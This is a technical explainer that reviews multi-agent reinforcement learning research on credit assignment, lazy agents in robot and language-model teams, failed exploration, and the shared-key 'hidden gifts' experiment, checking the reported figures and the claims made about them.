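In the paper that introduced MADDPG, Lowe and colleagues claim that the probability of a policy-gradient step in the right direction falls as 0.5ᴺ, where N is the number of agents. They assume that each agent chooses between two actions with equal probability and estimates the gradient from a single sample. The team receives a reward of 1 if all agents choose the same action and 0 otherwise.

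The proposition is false as stated. When every agent is equally likely to choose either action, neither action has a higher expected reward, so the true gradient is zero and no direction is correct. The proof in the appendix uses a different reward, which is 1 only if every agent chooses action 1. The proposition holds for that reward, and the chance for ten agents is 1 in 1,024.

In the other 1,023 cases, however, the reward and the estimated gradient are both zero, so the agents' policies stay the same rather than moving in a wrong direction. A batch of 1,000 samples has a 62% chance of containing at least one success, in which case the gradient estimated from the whole batch points in the right direction. Lowe and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial and note that the effect is strongest when rewards are sparse. The result mostly reflects how rarely untrained agents succeed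 together by chance, which is an exploration problem.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward gives each agent the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (a₋ᵢ, c))

Here a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is the teammates' part of it, and c is the default action, such as standing still. Amato traces the idea to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001.

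In the example with summed choices, a default of 0 makes each agent's difference reward equal to its own choice. This removes the noise, so one sample of each action is enough. In the game from the MADDPG proof, however, the team earns nothing if any agent switches away from action 1. The subtracted term is therefore always zero, and the difference reward is the same as the team reward, so even perfect credit of this kind would not help those agents.

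At each step, the subtracted term is the same whatever the agent does, so it does not change which action is best. But summing one-step difference rewards over an episode can mislead an agent, because its earlier actions affect the states it reaches later. For example, a robot might let a queue build up because it then gets more credit for clearing it. Rerunning the rest of the episode with the default action at that one step, and subtracting the rerun's return, is safer. This requires a simulator that can save and restore its full state.

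### COMA's learned version

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, which estimates a similar difference with a centralised critic and needs no reruns. Its baseline is the average value of all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by the agent's own policy, while its teammates' actions stay fixed:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

The two robots from the previous section earn 3 if both push a box and 1 for each parcel either one fetches. Suppose each robot pushes 20% of the time. If a robot's teammate pushes, the baseline is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so pushing gets 1.6 credit and fetching gets −0.4. If the teammate fetches, the baseline is 1.8, so pushing gets −0.8 and fetching gets 0.2.

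All four credits are correct, but the teammate fetches 80% of the time, so the average credit for pushing is −0.32 and the robot learns to fetch. Accurate credit does not produce cooperation when the team rarely tries the right joint action.

The original COMA paper reports that COMA learned faster and ended with better results than other multi-agent actor-critic methods in StarCraft battles. In the later benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, it did worst of nine algorithms on every particle task. Credit assignment may still have mattered in those tasks, because COMA's critic has to learn the value of each joint action from the shared reward and may have learned it badly. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) also calls the original critic incorrect because its input includes the state but not the agents' histories. Exact difference rewards from a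 simulator avoid both problems, so they are a better test than COMA.

### Lazy agents

The term "lazy agent" comes from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), in which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues introduced VDN. They found that when one central learner controlled two agents, it often learned to use one and leave the other idle. Once the first agent has a useful policy, exploration by the second hinders the first and lowers the team's reward, so the second learns to do little. They illustrate this with a football team in which the weaker player learns not to shoot.

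The football example is not really a case of wrong credit. Suppose the stronger player scores with 50% of shots and the weaker one with 10%, and only one of them can shoot. When the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team scores 0.4 fewer goals on average, so a difference reward that compares shooting with passing would also be −0.4. The weaker player is right to pass for now, but never gets the practice that might make it a good scorer. If each player had a separate ball, each of the weaker player's shots would add 0.1 goals on average, and the difference reward would isolate that benefit, which the stronger player's goals might otherwise hide.

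Sunehag and colleagues also describe spurious rewards, which an independent learner receives for something a teammate did out of its sight. VDN addresses this by learning one value per agent from that agent's own observations, so each value can best predict the rewards that depend on what its agent sees and does. They tested it on seven two-player tasks, with ten runs per task. In one task, Fetch, agents carry objects back to a drop point, and the team gets 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. In one recorded game, each agent's value rose before its own pick-ups and deliveries, although the reward signal never identified which agent had earned the points.

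VDN did much better overall than independent learners or a central learner. But on the Fetch map with a single corridor, VDN agents with separate networks still became lazy. Sharing weights helped, since a single network cannot easily learn to keep one agent busy and another idle. Agents that shared weights and also received a role label learned this task perfectly. VDN's success is therefore only partial evidence about credit assignment, even on tasks whose values it can represent.

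### Shapley values

Difference rewards have a blind spot when agents duplicate each other's work. If two robots both hold a door open, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit for a job that the team needed. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, solves this by averaging an agent's contribution over every possible group of teammates:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

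The sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i, and v(S) is what that group would earn. The result is the average amount agent i adds when the agents join the team one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three language-model agents that report findings. Each distinct finding counts once toward the team reward, which rises by 0.25 if the finding is true and falls by 0.0625 if it is false. The table adds difference rewards to this example for comparison, with "report nothing" as the default action.

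| Agent's report | Shared reward | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True findings A and B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| True finding A and one false | 0.25 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Three false | 0.25 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 |
| **Total** | **0.75** | **0** | **0.25** |

The Shapley values add up to the team's reward of 0.25, while the difference rewards give no credit for finding A. Wang (2024), in *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proves this adding-up property for a version that covers tasks with many steps. In that version, an agent that contributes nothing gets no credit, and agents that contribute equally get equal credit.

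However, Shapley values can reward duplication. In an example from He and colleagues, the second agent still receives 0.125 for repeating finding A, although they say that splitting the credit removes the incentive to copy a finding. A difference reward would be zero for the copy.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, since exact values require the return of every possible group, which means 1,024 groups for ten agents and about a million for twenty. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) reduces this to a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of candidates, but only when one language model proposes several answers. Wang's SQDDPG algorithm instead samples groups at random, and it used a single sample in most of the experiments. The experimenter also has to decide what an absent agent does, because removing a robot affects the team differently from leaving it standing in the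 corridor.

He and colleagues tested credit rules on teams of four copies of a 4-billion-parameter model. The agents searched software documentation for pairs of passages that contradict each other. They trained for 40 steps on the team's F1 score, which combines the share of reported pairs that are right with the share of real contradictions found. The table shows results on new documents.

| Training reward | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | F1, 8 agents |
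|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Each agent's own score | 12.2% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| Team score | 15.3% | 10.9% | 15.8% |
| Shapley-based credit | 58.4% | 15.9% | 20.1% |

The metric partly explains the fall in precision under the team score, so the fall doesn't prove that credit assignment is poor. He et al. prove that an extra claim raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. When F1 is near 10%, even a claim with a 6% chance of being right raises the expected score, so a team that reports many doubtful pairs may be doing what the score rewards. The F1 figures are better evidence of poor credit assignment. Shapley-based credit beat the team score by 5.0 points with four agents and 4.3 with eight, though with eight it was barely better than no training.

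### Lazy agents among language models

Shared rewards are now common in training teams of language models, and lazy agents have reappeared in these teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists lazy agents among five recurring failures.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed case, in which two agents take turns on mathematics problems. A planner sets the next goal and a reasoner does the calculations. Both use the same weights with different instructions. ReMA, an existing training method, gives every turn the same credit, based only on the final answer.

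To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one agent's turn and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, the planner and the reasoner both had substantial influence. During training, the reasoner's influence fell almost to zero as it began to leave its turns blank or repeat the planner. Accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. An instruction not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

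Zhang and colleagues trace part of the laziness to the loss function, which divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so the division rewarded laziness. Zhang and colleagues say the bias also favours short conversations when the answer is wrong, but in that case the division disfavours them, because the shorter conversation gets the larger penalty per turn.

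Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, drops this division, rewards turns that influence what follows, and lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | One agent | Two agents, ReMA | Two agents, Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.08% | 51.97% | 58.43% |
| 14 billion parameters | 58.05% | 57.24% | 62.49% |

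On Olympiad Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.34% with the full method. Restoring the loss's division by the number of turns lowered the score by 4.5 points, removing the influence reward lowered it by 7.0, and removing restarts lowered it by 1.8. Some of what looked like a credit problem was therefore a flaw in the loss, so it is worth inspecting the loss before adding a credit method. A mistake that misleads the planner also has a great deal of influence, so influence is not the same as contribution.

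*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward much closer to a difference reward. A Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the reward for that answer minus the reward when the Solver works alone. With one training algorithm, GRPO, this beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models. The gains on MATH500 were 1.0 to 2.2 points, but one model fell from 57.5% to 45.0% on another test. Each result comes from a single run, and the counterfactual method used extra computation.

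Li and colleagues also removed the Thinker from three trained teams. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4%, from 53.4% to 52.0% and from 77.6% to 76.0%. The Thinkers contributed something, but the two smaller drops were only seven and eight problems out of 500. Some of the loss may have come from giving the Solver a kind of input it had not trained on.

Subtracting the Solver's solo result provably leaves the expected update unchanged, provided that result does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. A shared reward therefore already moves each agent in the right direction on average. Individual credit can help by reducing the noise around that average, and so can a larger batch.

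This may be why Zarov and colleagues' large batches were enough without any individual credit. Their organisations' average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. The agents also came to divide the work differently, and the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with individual credit, which might have learned faster. They note that the developers of another system, Kimi K2.5, trained only the agent that hands out the work, partly because they thought credit among the others was too ambiguous.

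### Interventions and their outcomes

| Result | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Exact difference rewards restore cooperation, and much larger batches with shared reward also help | Noise from teammates' contributions |
| Exact difference rewards change nothing, but earlier team rewards help | Delay between action and reward |
| Neither helps | Exploration, non-stationarity or an earlier fault |
| The data needed grows with the number of agents under shared reward but not under difference rewards | Credit among agents |
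| Two agents fail as badly as ten at the same difficulty | Something other than team size |
| Removing an agent costs nothing, and a competent scripted replacement raises the return | A lazy agent |
| Removing an agent costs nothing, and the replacement doesn't help either | A task with no work for that agent |

Exact difference rewards take a lot of computation. With ten agents and 25 steps, crediting every action takes 250 reruns per episode. The comparison team with shared reward should get the same amount of simulated experience, or the extra data could explain any improvement. Each team also needs its own tuning, because difference rewards are often much smaller than team rewards and may need a different learning rate.

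Adding agents can also make the task itself harder, because more robots in one warehouse get in each other's way. You can keep the difficulty fixed by running several copies of the task side by side and giving every agent the sum of the rewards from all copies. Each agent's own job stays the same, and only the irrelevant part of its reward grows. A control group receives the reward from its own copy alone. If a small team learns well in the control group but fails when its reward includes those from nine other copies, the algorithm cannot learn with that much noise in the reward.

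The experimenter can also reduce noise in the original team by replacing some teammates with scripted agents that do the same job without randomness. This also removes non-stationarity, so an improvement could come from either change. The experimenter can find out which by comparing fixed teammates that explore with fixed teammates that don't, as in the previous section. If noise caused the failure, it either hid the learner's own contribution or made cooperation less worthwhile. Difference rewards remove only the first effect, so the experimenter can use them to distinguish the two.

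Removing agents one at a time can miss redundancy. If two robots cover for each other, removing either one doesn't reduce deliveries, but removing both may stop deliveries altogether. For this reason, it helps to test removing pairs before calling either robot lazy. Retraining a smaller team from scratch then shows whether the task needed both robots.

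## Test for failed exploration

A team that never tries the cooperative act will not learn it, even with accurate credit and stable teammates. If an agent picks one of three actions at random on 10% of steps, it tries each action it does not already prefer about once in 30 steps. If an act is rewarded only when two agents do their parts at the same step, it happens by chance about once in 900 steps. If it needs four agents, it happens about once in 810,000 steps. An act that takes several steps in a row is even rarer.

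More exploration makes these coincidences more common, but it also disturbs what the team has already learned. If each of n agents explores at rate ε, the chance that at least one explores at a given step is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*). For ten agents with ε at 10%, this is 65%, so some agent acts at random on most steps. Weng and Lee's 900 agents, which shared one network, also cooperated less as exploration rose.

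Agents may rarely try the cooperative act, but they may also try it often and still undervalue it, or learn it and later lose it. These failures need different remedies.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced the climbing game, which shows how agents can undervalue an act that they have tried many times. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the same payoff:

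| | Column agent: A | Column agent: B | Column agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row agent: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row agent: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Early in training, both agents choose almost at random. The row agent's three actions then average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, and the column agent's average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so both learn to prefer C. Random play produces the payoff of 11 one time in nine, so the agents do receive it, but the other payoffs for the same action pull its average below zero.

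Claus and Boutilier tracked Q-learning agents playing this game as exploration declined. Both agents first chose C, for a payoff of 5. The row agent then found that B yields 6 when the column agent chooses C, so it switched to B. After that, the column agent found that B yields 7 and switched too. They stayed there because neither can gain by switching alone.

How far the agents climb depends on how much they still explore. Suppose each agent chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise takes its preferred action. The row agent gains by switching from C to B only when ε is below 12%, and the column agent then gains by making the same switch only when ε is below about 8%. With ε fixed at 10%, the row agent would switch but the column agent would not, so the team would stay at 6.

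The payoff of 11 is much harder to reach. If the partner plays A with probability p and otherwise C, then A earns 11p on average and C earns 5(1 − p), so A is better only when p is above 5/16, or about 31%. The requirement is stricter once the agents have reached 7. If the column agent plays B whenever it doesn't play A, it must play A more than 73% of the time before A is the row agent's best choice.

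Claus and Boutilier prove that agents like these settle on an equilibrium if exploration declines suitably, but it need not be the best one. Agents that observed each other's actions and learned a value for every joint action did little better. They had learned that a reward of 11 was available, but they still averaged the joint values over their partner's expected actions, much as a policy trained with a centralised critic does.

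Relative overgeneralisation is the preference for an action that is fairly good with any partner action over one that is best with the right partner action. Wei and Luke (2016) point out in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* that it can pull agents towards a poor equilibrium even when they explore a great deal. Extra random exploration can make the problem worse because it makes the partner less predictable.

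### Learning more from good results than from bad ones

One remedy is to stop averaging an action's results. Distributed Q-learning, the most optimistic method, raises an action's value when a result beats the current estimate and ignores worse results. In the climbing game, the row agent's values rise to 11, 7 and 5, so it chooses A.

Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It uses a learning rate α for results above the current estimate and a smaller rate β for results below it:

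Q ← Q + α(y − Q) if y ≥ Q, and Q ← Q + β(y − Q) if y < Q

Here y is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and a random partner, the row agent's estimates in the climbing game level out at about 6.7 for A, 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C. The agent now prefers A, although A's true average reward is still −6.3.

Lenient learning starts out optimistic and gradually becomes ordinary averaging. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature T that falls by 0.5% every time the agent chooses the action. The agent ignores a lower-than-expected result with probability e^(−1/(θT)), where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. With their default settings, this probability falls from 98% to about 5% after the agent has chosen the action 1,000 times.

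The simplest forms of optimism fail when rewards are noisy. Suppose the reward when both agents choose B is 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always 7. An agent that remembers only the best result for each action values B at 14 and prefers it to A. Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on three versions of the climbing game with the same average rewards, tuning the settings for each version. The table shows how often the agents learned to choose A together.

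| Method | No noise | Some payoffs noisy | All payoffs noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient learning | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Matignon and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their hysteretic learners reached the best joint action in 82% of trials when some payoffs were noisy. When all payoffs were noisy, they never reached it, compared with 26% of trials in Wei and Luke's runs. Matignon and colleagues had also tuned their exploration schedules, so the difference between the studies shows how sensitive these methods are to their settings. Starting values also matter, because an optimistic learner is slow to correct an estimate that starts too high. In Wei and Luke's tests without noise, lenient learning quickly got worse when the initial values were above 10.

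*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects these methods with research on risk attitudes, and notes that the same idea has also been applied to policy-gradient methods such as PPO. An optimistic agent behaves like a risk-seeking one, which fits the finding in *The Price of Paranoia* that risk aversion makes joint hunting less attractive.

Switching a Q-learning team to the hysteretic update is an easy test. If the task has little randomness and the team now cooperates, relative overgeneralisation is a likely cause of the earlier failure. The change could also have helped because a small β keeps agents from overreacting when their teammates' policies change. If the team still fails to cooperate, the result is ambiguous too, because no update rule can teach agents to prefer a joint action that is missing from the data.

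### MADDPG and DDPG when rewards are sparse

A centralised critic can reinforce cooperation only after the agents have discovered it by chance. *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2019) tested whether pushing agents to coordinate would help them find good joint behaviour sooner.

In a small first example, two agents act like the wheels of a vehicle and move only if both choose the same direction. Q-learning agents learned much faster when the second agent chose whether to match the first, rather than choosing a direction itself. Separate agents would not have this advantage, because matching depends on a choice the partner makes at the same moment.

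Roy and colleagues therefore designed two methods that work with separate agents:

- **TeamReg** trains each agent to predict its teammates' actions from its own observation. It also pushes each agent to act as its teammates predict.
- **CoachReg** gives each agent four sub-policies. During training, a coach that receives everyone's observations picks one sub-policy for the whole team, and the agents learn to make the same choice from their own observations. The coach is absent after training.

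They added each method to MADDPG and tested it on four particle tasks. In Spread, three agents earn a point per step for each landmark they cover and lose points for collisions. In Bounce, two agents joined by a spring have to deflect a falling ball towards a target for a reward of 10. In Compromise, two joined agents each earn 10 for reaching their own landmark, which then moves. In Chase, two predators pursue a faster, scripted prey and earn a point per step for each predator touching it.

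Roy and colleagues tested 50 random settings for every algorithm on every task, with three seeds per setting. They then retrained the best setting with ten seeds for 30,000 episodes. The table shows the mean return and its standard error.

| Task | DDPG | MADDPG | With TeamReg | With CoachReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 133 ± 12 | 159 ± 6 | 216 ± 12 | 210 ± 12 |
| Bounce | 3.6 ± 1.4 | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 5.8 ± 1.3 | 7.4 ± 1.2 |
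| Compromise | 19.1 ± 1.2 | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 8.8 ± 0.9 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Chase | 727 ± 87 | 834 ± 80 | 917 ± 90 | 949 ± 54 |

MADDPG almost never did significantly better than DDPG, despite its centralised critics. The clearest gap was in Spread, and even there it was just under two standard errors.

The results for Bounce look as if agents either found the solution or didn't. If four of ten seeds always hit the target and six never did, the mean would be 4.0 and the standard error 1.6, as reported for MADDPG. The other figures for Bounce are also compatible with a mix of successful and failed seeds.

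The new methods show clear gains in Spread, as does CoachReg in Compromise. In Bounce and Chase, the gains are less than two standard errors, so chance could explain them. A version of CoachReg without the coach scored 221 in Spread, which suggests that the gain there came from having several sub-policies rather than from synchronising them.

TeamReg did badly in Compromise, the only task with individual rewards. When the pressure to be predictable was strong, one agent often became docile and let the other drag it around. The docile agent was sometimes dragged onto its own landmark by chance, learned that reaching it earned a reward, and began to pull against its partner. The partner had never learned to compromise, so the average return fell.

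Roy and colleagues also trained three attackers to score against a defender and a goalkeeper in a football simulator. MADDPG had a mean return of 0.004, TeamReg 0.006 and CoachReg 0.088, so only the CoachReg agents scored with any regularity, and even they scored rarely. In a six-agent version of Spread, no method solved the task.

These results support the idea that coordinated exploration can help, but they do not prove that failed exploration held MADDPG back. Roy and colleagues did not report how often the ordinary MADDPG agents came across successful joint behaviour during training.

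### Bottlenecks that earn no reward

Molinghen, Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Laser Learning Environment*, did check this for some of their agents. In this grid game, a laser kills any agent whose colour differs from the beam's, but an agent of the same colour can block the beam by standing in it so that others can pass. The team earns 1 point for each gem, 1 for each agent that reaches an exit and 1 more if all of them do, but nothing for blocking a laser. The team loses 1 point for each death, and the episode ends when an agent dies.

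The main test map has four agents, four gems, three lasers and a maximum score of 9. Molinghen and colleagues trained IQL, VDN and QMIX on it for a million steps with 20 seeds each. VDN did best, but its best policy scored only 6. The red and yellow agents blocked lasers for each other, collected gems and left, while the green and blue agents stayed trapped behind a beam.

The agents had therefore learned to coordinate at a single moment, but not that red and yellow should wait for the other two. In a smaller example, the red agent's estimated value was 2.56 for staying in the beam and about −1 for moves that would expose its partner.

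Discounting probably made this harder to learn. With the discount factor of 0.95 used here, a ten-step wait lowers the value of the red agent's later rewards by 40%. The wait is worthwhile only if the green and blue agents cross during it, and they have little reason to approach a beam that usually kills them.

Three common additions to VDN did not solve the problem:

- Prioritised replay, which trains more often on surprising experiences, lowered the score. In all 20 runs, no episode ended with more than half the agents at the exits, so the method had no complete success to replay.
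- Three-step returns, which pass rewards back over several steps at once, also lowered the score. Molinghen and colleagues suggest that the only signal near a laser was often a death, so the agents learned to keep away.
- A curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states made little difference to the score, although three of the four agents very occasionally got out.

The check on the prioritised-replay runs is the most useful for diagnosis because it shows that those teams never experienced the outcome they were supposed to learn. The study covers only value-based methods and a fairly short training run, so it does not show that other algorithms would fail on the map.

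### Never found, or found and lost?

The first step with any failing team is to count how often the cooperative act occurs in the training data. If it never occurs in N independent episodes, its average rate is probably below 3/N. If it occurs often, the agents must be undervaluing it or failing to sustain it. Three interventions can then narrow down the cause.

One test is to start episodes near the goal. On the laser map, for example, an episode could start with the red agent already blocking its beam and the green and blue agents next to it. When the team succeeds reliably, the experimenter moves the start back a few steps. Some episodes should still begin at the original start, and only these should count towards the final result. If the team learns the whole task this way, its original problem was reaching the rewarding part. If it gets stuck when the start moves back past a particular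 step, that step is the bottleneck. A team that fails even one step from success has some other problem. Agents with memory should reach the new start by replaying scripted actions from the original one, so that their memory matches the situation.

**One test is to add cooperative demonstrations to the replay buffer.** A scripted team can provide them, and their share of each training batch should stay fixed so that new data do not crowd them out. A second team should receive the same number of demonstrations from competent agents that do not cooperate, to show whether any good data would have helped. If all other data in the climbing game come from random play, A looks better than C only when demonstrations of both agents choosing A make up more than 46% of the row agent's examples of A and more than 58% of the column agent's. A few demonstrations can therefore fail even when the agents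 would cooperate if they valued A correctly. A large share can make A look good regardless of what the partner currently does, so training should continue after the demonstrations are removed. This test does not suit PPO, which discards old data.

**The experimenter can start the team from a cooperative policy.** They train the networks to imitate a cooperative script, as in the test of the architecture, and then resume normal learning. If the team keeps cooperating, the policy is stable and the original team failed to reach it. If the team stops cooperating, finding the policy sooner would not have been enough to sustain cooperation.

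The climbing game without noise would pass this last test. If both agents start by preferring A, neither gains by switching as long as ε is below 52%, yet ordinary Q-learners that start with random play usually don't end up at A. Wei and Luke describe the opposite case in the version with noisy payoffs. In one run, both agents valued A most highly after about 2,000 steps but had switched to C by about step 2,500. Wei and Luke call this "optimal policy destruction" and attribute it to agents exploring while their partners did not. Stopping exploration at a suitable point reduced it.

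A stable cooperative policy can look unstable if training starts with an untrained critic or too much exploration. A new critic's value estimates are almost random, so the critic needs training on the fixed cooperative policy before the policy starts to change. Exploration should resume at its late-training level, because many Q-learners begin with entirely random actions, which would overwrite the policy at once.

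If the team still stops cooperating, the experimenter can freeze all but one agent, and test with and without exploration by the frozen agents, to separate noise from non-stationarity as described earlier. If the learning agent stops cooperating even when its frozen teammates do not explore, its reward may favour defecting after all, or its value estimates may be wrong.

### Exploring towards a goal

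Recent methods try to give agents a direction before they have earned any reward. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, replace the reward with a description of the desired outcome. In StarCraft-like battles, the goal is to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. Their method, ICRL, works as follows:

1. The agents play an episode while aiming for the goal and store what happened.
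2. The algorithm pairs an agent's observation and action with an outcome that the team reached later in the same episode. It also forms mismatched pairs with outcomes from elsewhere.
3. Two networks learn to represent matching pairs as close together and mismatched pairs as far apart.
4. The policy learns to choose actions that lie close to the goal in this representation.

Even a lost battle contains information about which actions tend to lead to which levels of enemy health, but ordinary methods learn almost nothing from it when the reward is 1 for winning and 0 otherwise.

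Nimonkar and colleagues compared ICRL with IPPO and MAPPO on five maps, using five seeds and this win-only reward. On the easiest map, 3m, the highest average win rate during training was 94% for ICRL, 36% for MAPPO and 0% for IPPO. On the other four, ICRL reached 84% to 100%, while IPPO and MAPPO never won. MASER and LAGMA, two methods designed for sparse rewards, reached 1% and 0% on the one map where they were tested.

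On the same map, 2s3z, the ICRL agents tried several joint strategies before their first win. They fled at first, then stood still and fired, and later attacked the same target together. Adding random noise to MAPPO's actions or network weights, or rewarding it for varied actions, produced no wins, so exploration evidently needed direction, not just more randomness.

The comparison favours ICRL in one respect, because its agents learn from the goal that enemy health matters. ICRL did even better when the goal was a complete example observation with every enemy's health at zero, but the agents could still see from that goal what success looks like. The settings for IPPO and MAPPO also came from earlier work and may not have suited such a sparse reward. On a map with five agents and random starting positions, MAPPO ended with a higher average win rate than ICRL, perhaps because the random starts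 already exposed it to more situations. Winning also does not prove that the agents respond to one another, since Ellis and colleagues' MAPPO agents won just as often on 2s3z without observations.

ICRL can still work as a test when the desired outcome is easy to describe. If it solves a task using the same observations and actions as other methods that get no reward, then the task is learnable and the lack of feedback was probably a large part of the problem.

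Other methods add a bonus for exploring. A simple novelty bonus can send each agent to places that are new to it, even if this doesn't help the team. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) instead compares the likelihood of an agent's actual observation with that of a counterfactual one, and rewards the agent when the difference matters for the team's joint experience. In continuous tasks with sparse rewards, agents with this bonus learned faster and explored more selectively. But a method built for joint exploration can still fail, as MAVEN did in the shared-key task described in the next section.

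## Separate the causes in one task: the shared-key experiment

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) uses a task small enough to check several suspected causes one after another. Two agents share a four-by-four grid with two locked doors and one key. Each agent can open only its own door, and only while it holds the key. Opening its door earns an agent a reward of 0.5. If both doors open, each agent gets another 1.0 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the episode ends after 150 steps.

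The agents, doors and key start in random places. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and can move forward, turn left or right, pick up the key, drop it or open a door. Malenfant and Richards call this the Manitokan task, after a practice among Plains Indigenous nations of leaving goods at effigies for others to use.

Both doors can open only if the first agent drops the key after using it. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner dropped it or nobody has picked it up yet, so the paper calls the drop a "hidden gift".

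An agent that has opened its door gains no reward by keeping the key and loses none by dropping it. If the partner then opens its own door with probability p, dropping the key raises the first agent's expected reward by p, ignoring discounting. The task is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, but the benefit of dropping the key is close to zero while the partner rarely manages to open its door.

### Baselines that ended below random play

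Malenfant and Richards trained nine methods with ten seeds each. Every run used 32 parallel copies of the environment with 10,000 episodes per copy, or 320,000 episodes in total. They searched for good settings among those in the original papers but do not report the size of the search.

Random play opened both doors in only a few per cent of episodes, and every trained team ended below that. The teams failed in different ways:

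| Method | Own doors | Use of the key |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO and SAF, which lets agents communicate | Learned | Almost never dropped it |
| IPPO | Learned | One agent dropped it more often as the other did so less |
| PG, a plain actor-critic policy gradient | Learned | Dropped it occasionally, with some joint success |
| COMA | Collapsed | Dropped it occasionally, with no joint success |
| VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, a less restricted relative | Collapsed | Stopped dropping it |
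| MAVEN, an exploration method | No good policy | Stopped dropping it |

Teams trained with MAPPO, SAF and, for the most part, IPPO and PG therefore ended up selfish, while the other teams stopped doing even their individual jobs well. Malenfant and Richards attribute COMA's collapse to its baseline, which made the loss strongly negative. But a policy-gradient loss can also be negative when training is going well, so the negative loss does not establish the cause.

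A complete lack of joint successes cannot explain these results. If random play succeeds 3% of the time, a batch of 32 episodes has a 62% chance of containing at least one success. The value-decomposition teams also sometimes performed the cooperative act, dropping the key, early in training and later stopped.

Making the policies more random raised joint success slightly but lowered the reward of the PPO agents. It brought VDN and QMIX roughly back to the level of random play. This is weak evidence about exploration, because the PPO version mainly slowed the policy's learning, and a team that hardly learns stays close to random.

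The control task had one agent, one door and one key. PPO and PG learned it, but DQN never exceeded 50% success, even after an extensive search over its settings. The collapse of VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN is therefore hard to interpret, because they are also Q-learning methods and may have failed to learn to open a door before sharing the key became relevant. MAPPO and IPPO are better cases for studying cooperation because they learned to open their own doors.

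### Extra information for the agents

An agent should drop the key only after opening its door, so it needs to know whether the door is open and whether it holds the key. Malenfant and Richards added both signals to the agents' observations under MAPPO, QMIX, COMA and PG. All four methods still ended up performing worse than random play. Agents trained with MAPPO and PG learned to open their own doors, but those trained with QMIX and COMA collapsed again.

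With these signals, a simple rule is enough for cooperation: once the door is open, an agent drops the key and never picks it up again. The networks could represent this rule, so missing information about the door and key does not explain the failure.

They then gave each agent its own last action as an input. With a recurrent network, the agent could remember that it had dropped the key before a collective reward arrived. PG improved to far above random play, although its success varied a lot. MAPPO, QMIX and COMA did not improve.

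One past action was enough for PG, which did worse with two or four, and about as well with eight or sixteen as with one. Missing information can't explain the drop, because two past actions include the latest one. Shuffling the order of eight past actions reduced success almost to zero, so the agents were using the order.

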